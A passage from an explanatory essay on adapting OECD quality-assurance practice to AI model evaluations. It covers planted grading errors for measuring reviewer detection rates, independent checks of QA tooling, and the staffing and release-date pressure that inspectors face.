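QA can also plant known faults among the runs it gives to reviewers. If it plants 20 grading errors and the reviewers find 14, their detection rate for errors like these is about 70%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the detection rate for natural errors is probably lower. The team must keep runs with planted faults out of the reported scores.

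The scanner also needs an independent check. The OECD calls for one when QA helps implement computer systems for its own work. The company could ask engineers from an unrelated team to test the scanner, or hire an outside specialist.

### Inspectors under release pressure

Independent inspectors may still find it hard to delay a profitable release. The pressure is greatest at the end, because report inspections take up 24 of the mix's 58 days. If all 12 reports arrive in the final week, QA needs five inspectors to finish on time. A manager might then suggest inspecting four reports and accepting the other eight unread.

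Better planning can remove some of this pressure. QA can check raw data while the evaluations are in progress, and study directors can finish their reports at different times. The company should also set the minimum inspections before anyone knows the scores. The OECD suggests that a laboratory's procedures specify which parts of every study QA must inspect. Under such a rule, a manager who wants to skip an inspection has to approve a written exception, which would appear in the QA statement.

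The OECD requires those responsible for QA to have access to different levels of management. An AI company could go further by having QA report to a board committee that does not set the release date. Outside inspectors may find it easier to object than employees who hope for promotion, although the company can choose not to rehire them.

None of these measures guarantees enough time or staff. Management could approve the 58-day mix and then assign one inspector for a four-week evaluation period. She would have about 20 working days, fewer than the report inspections alone require.
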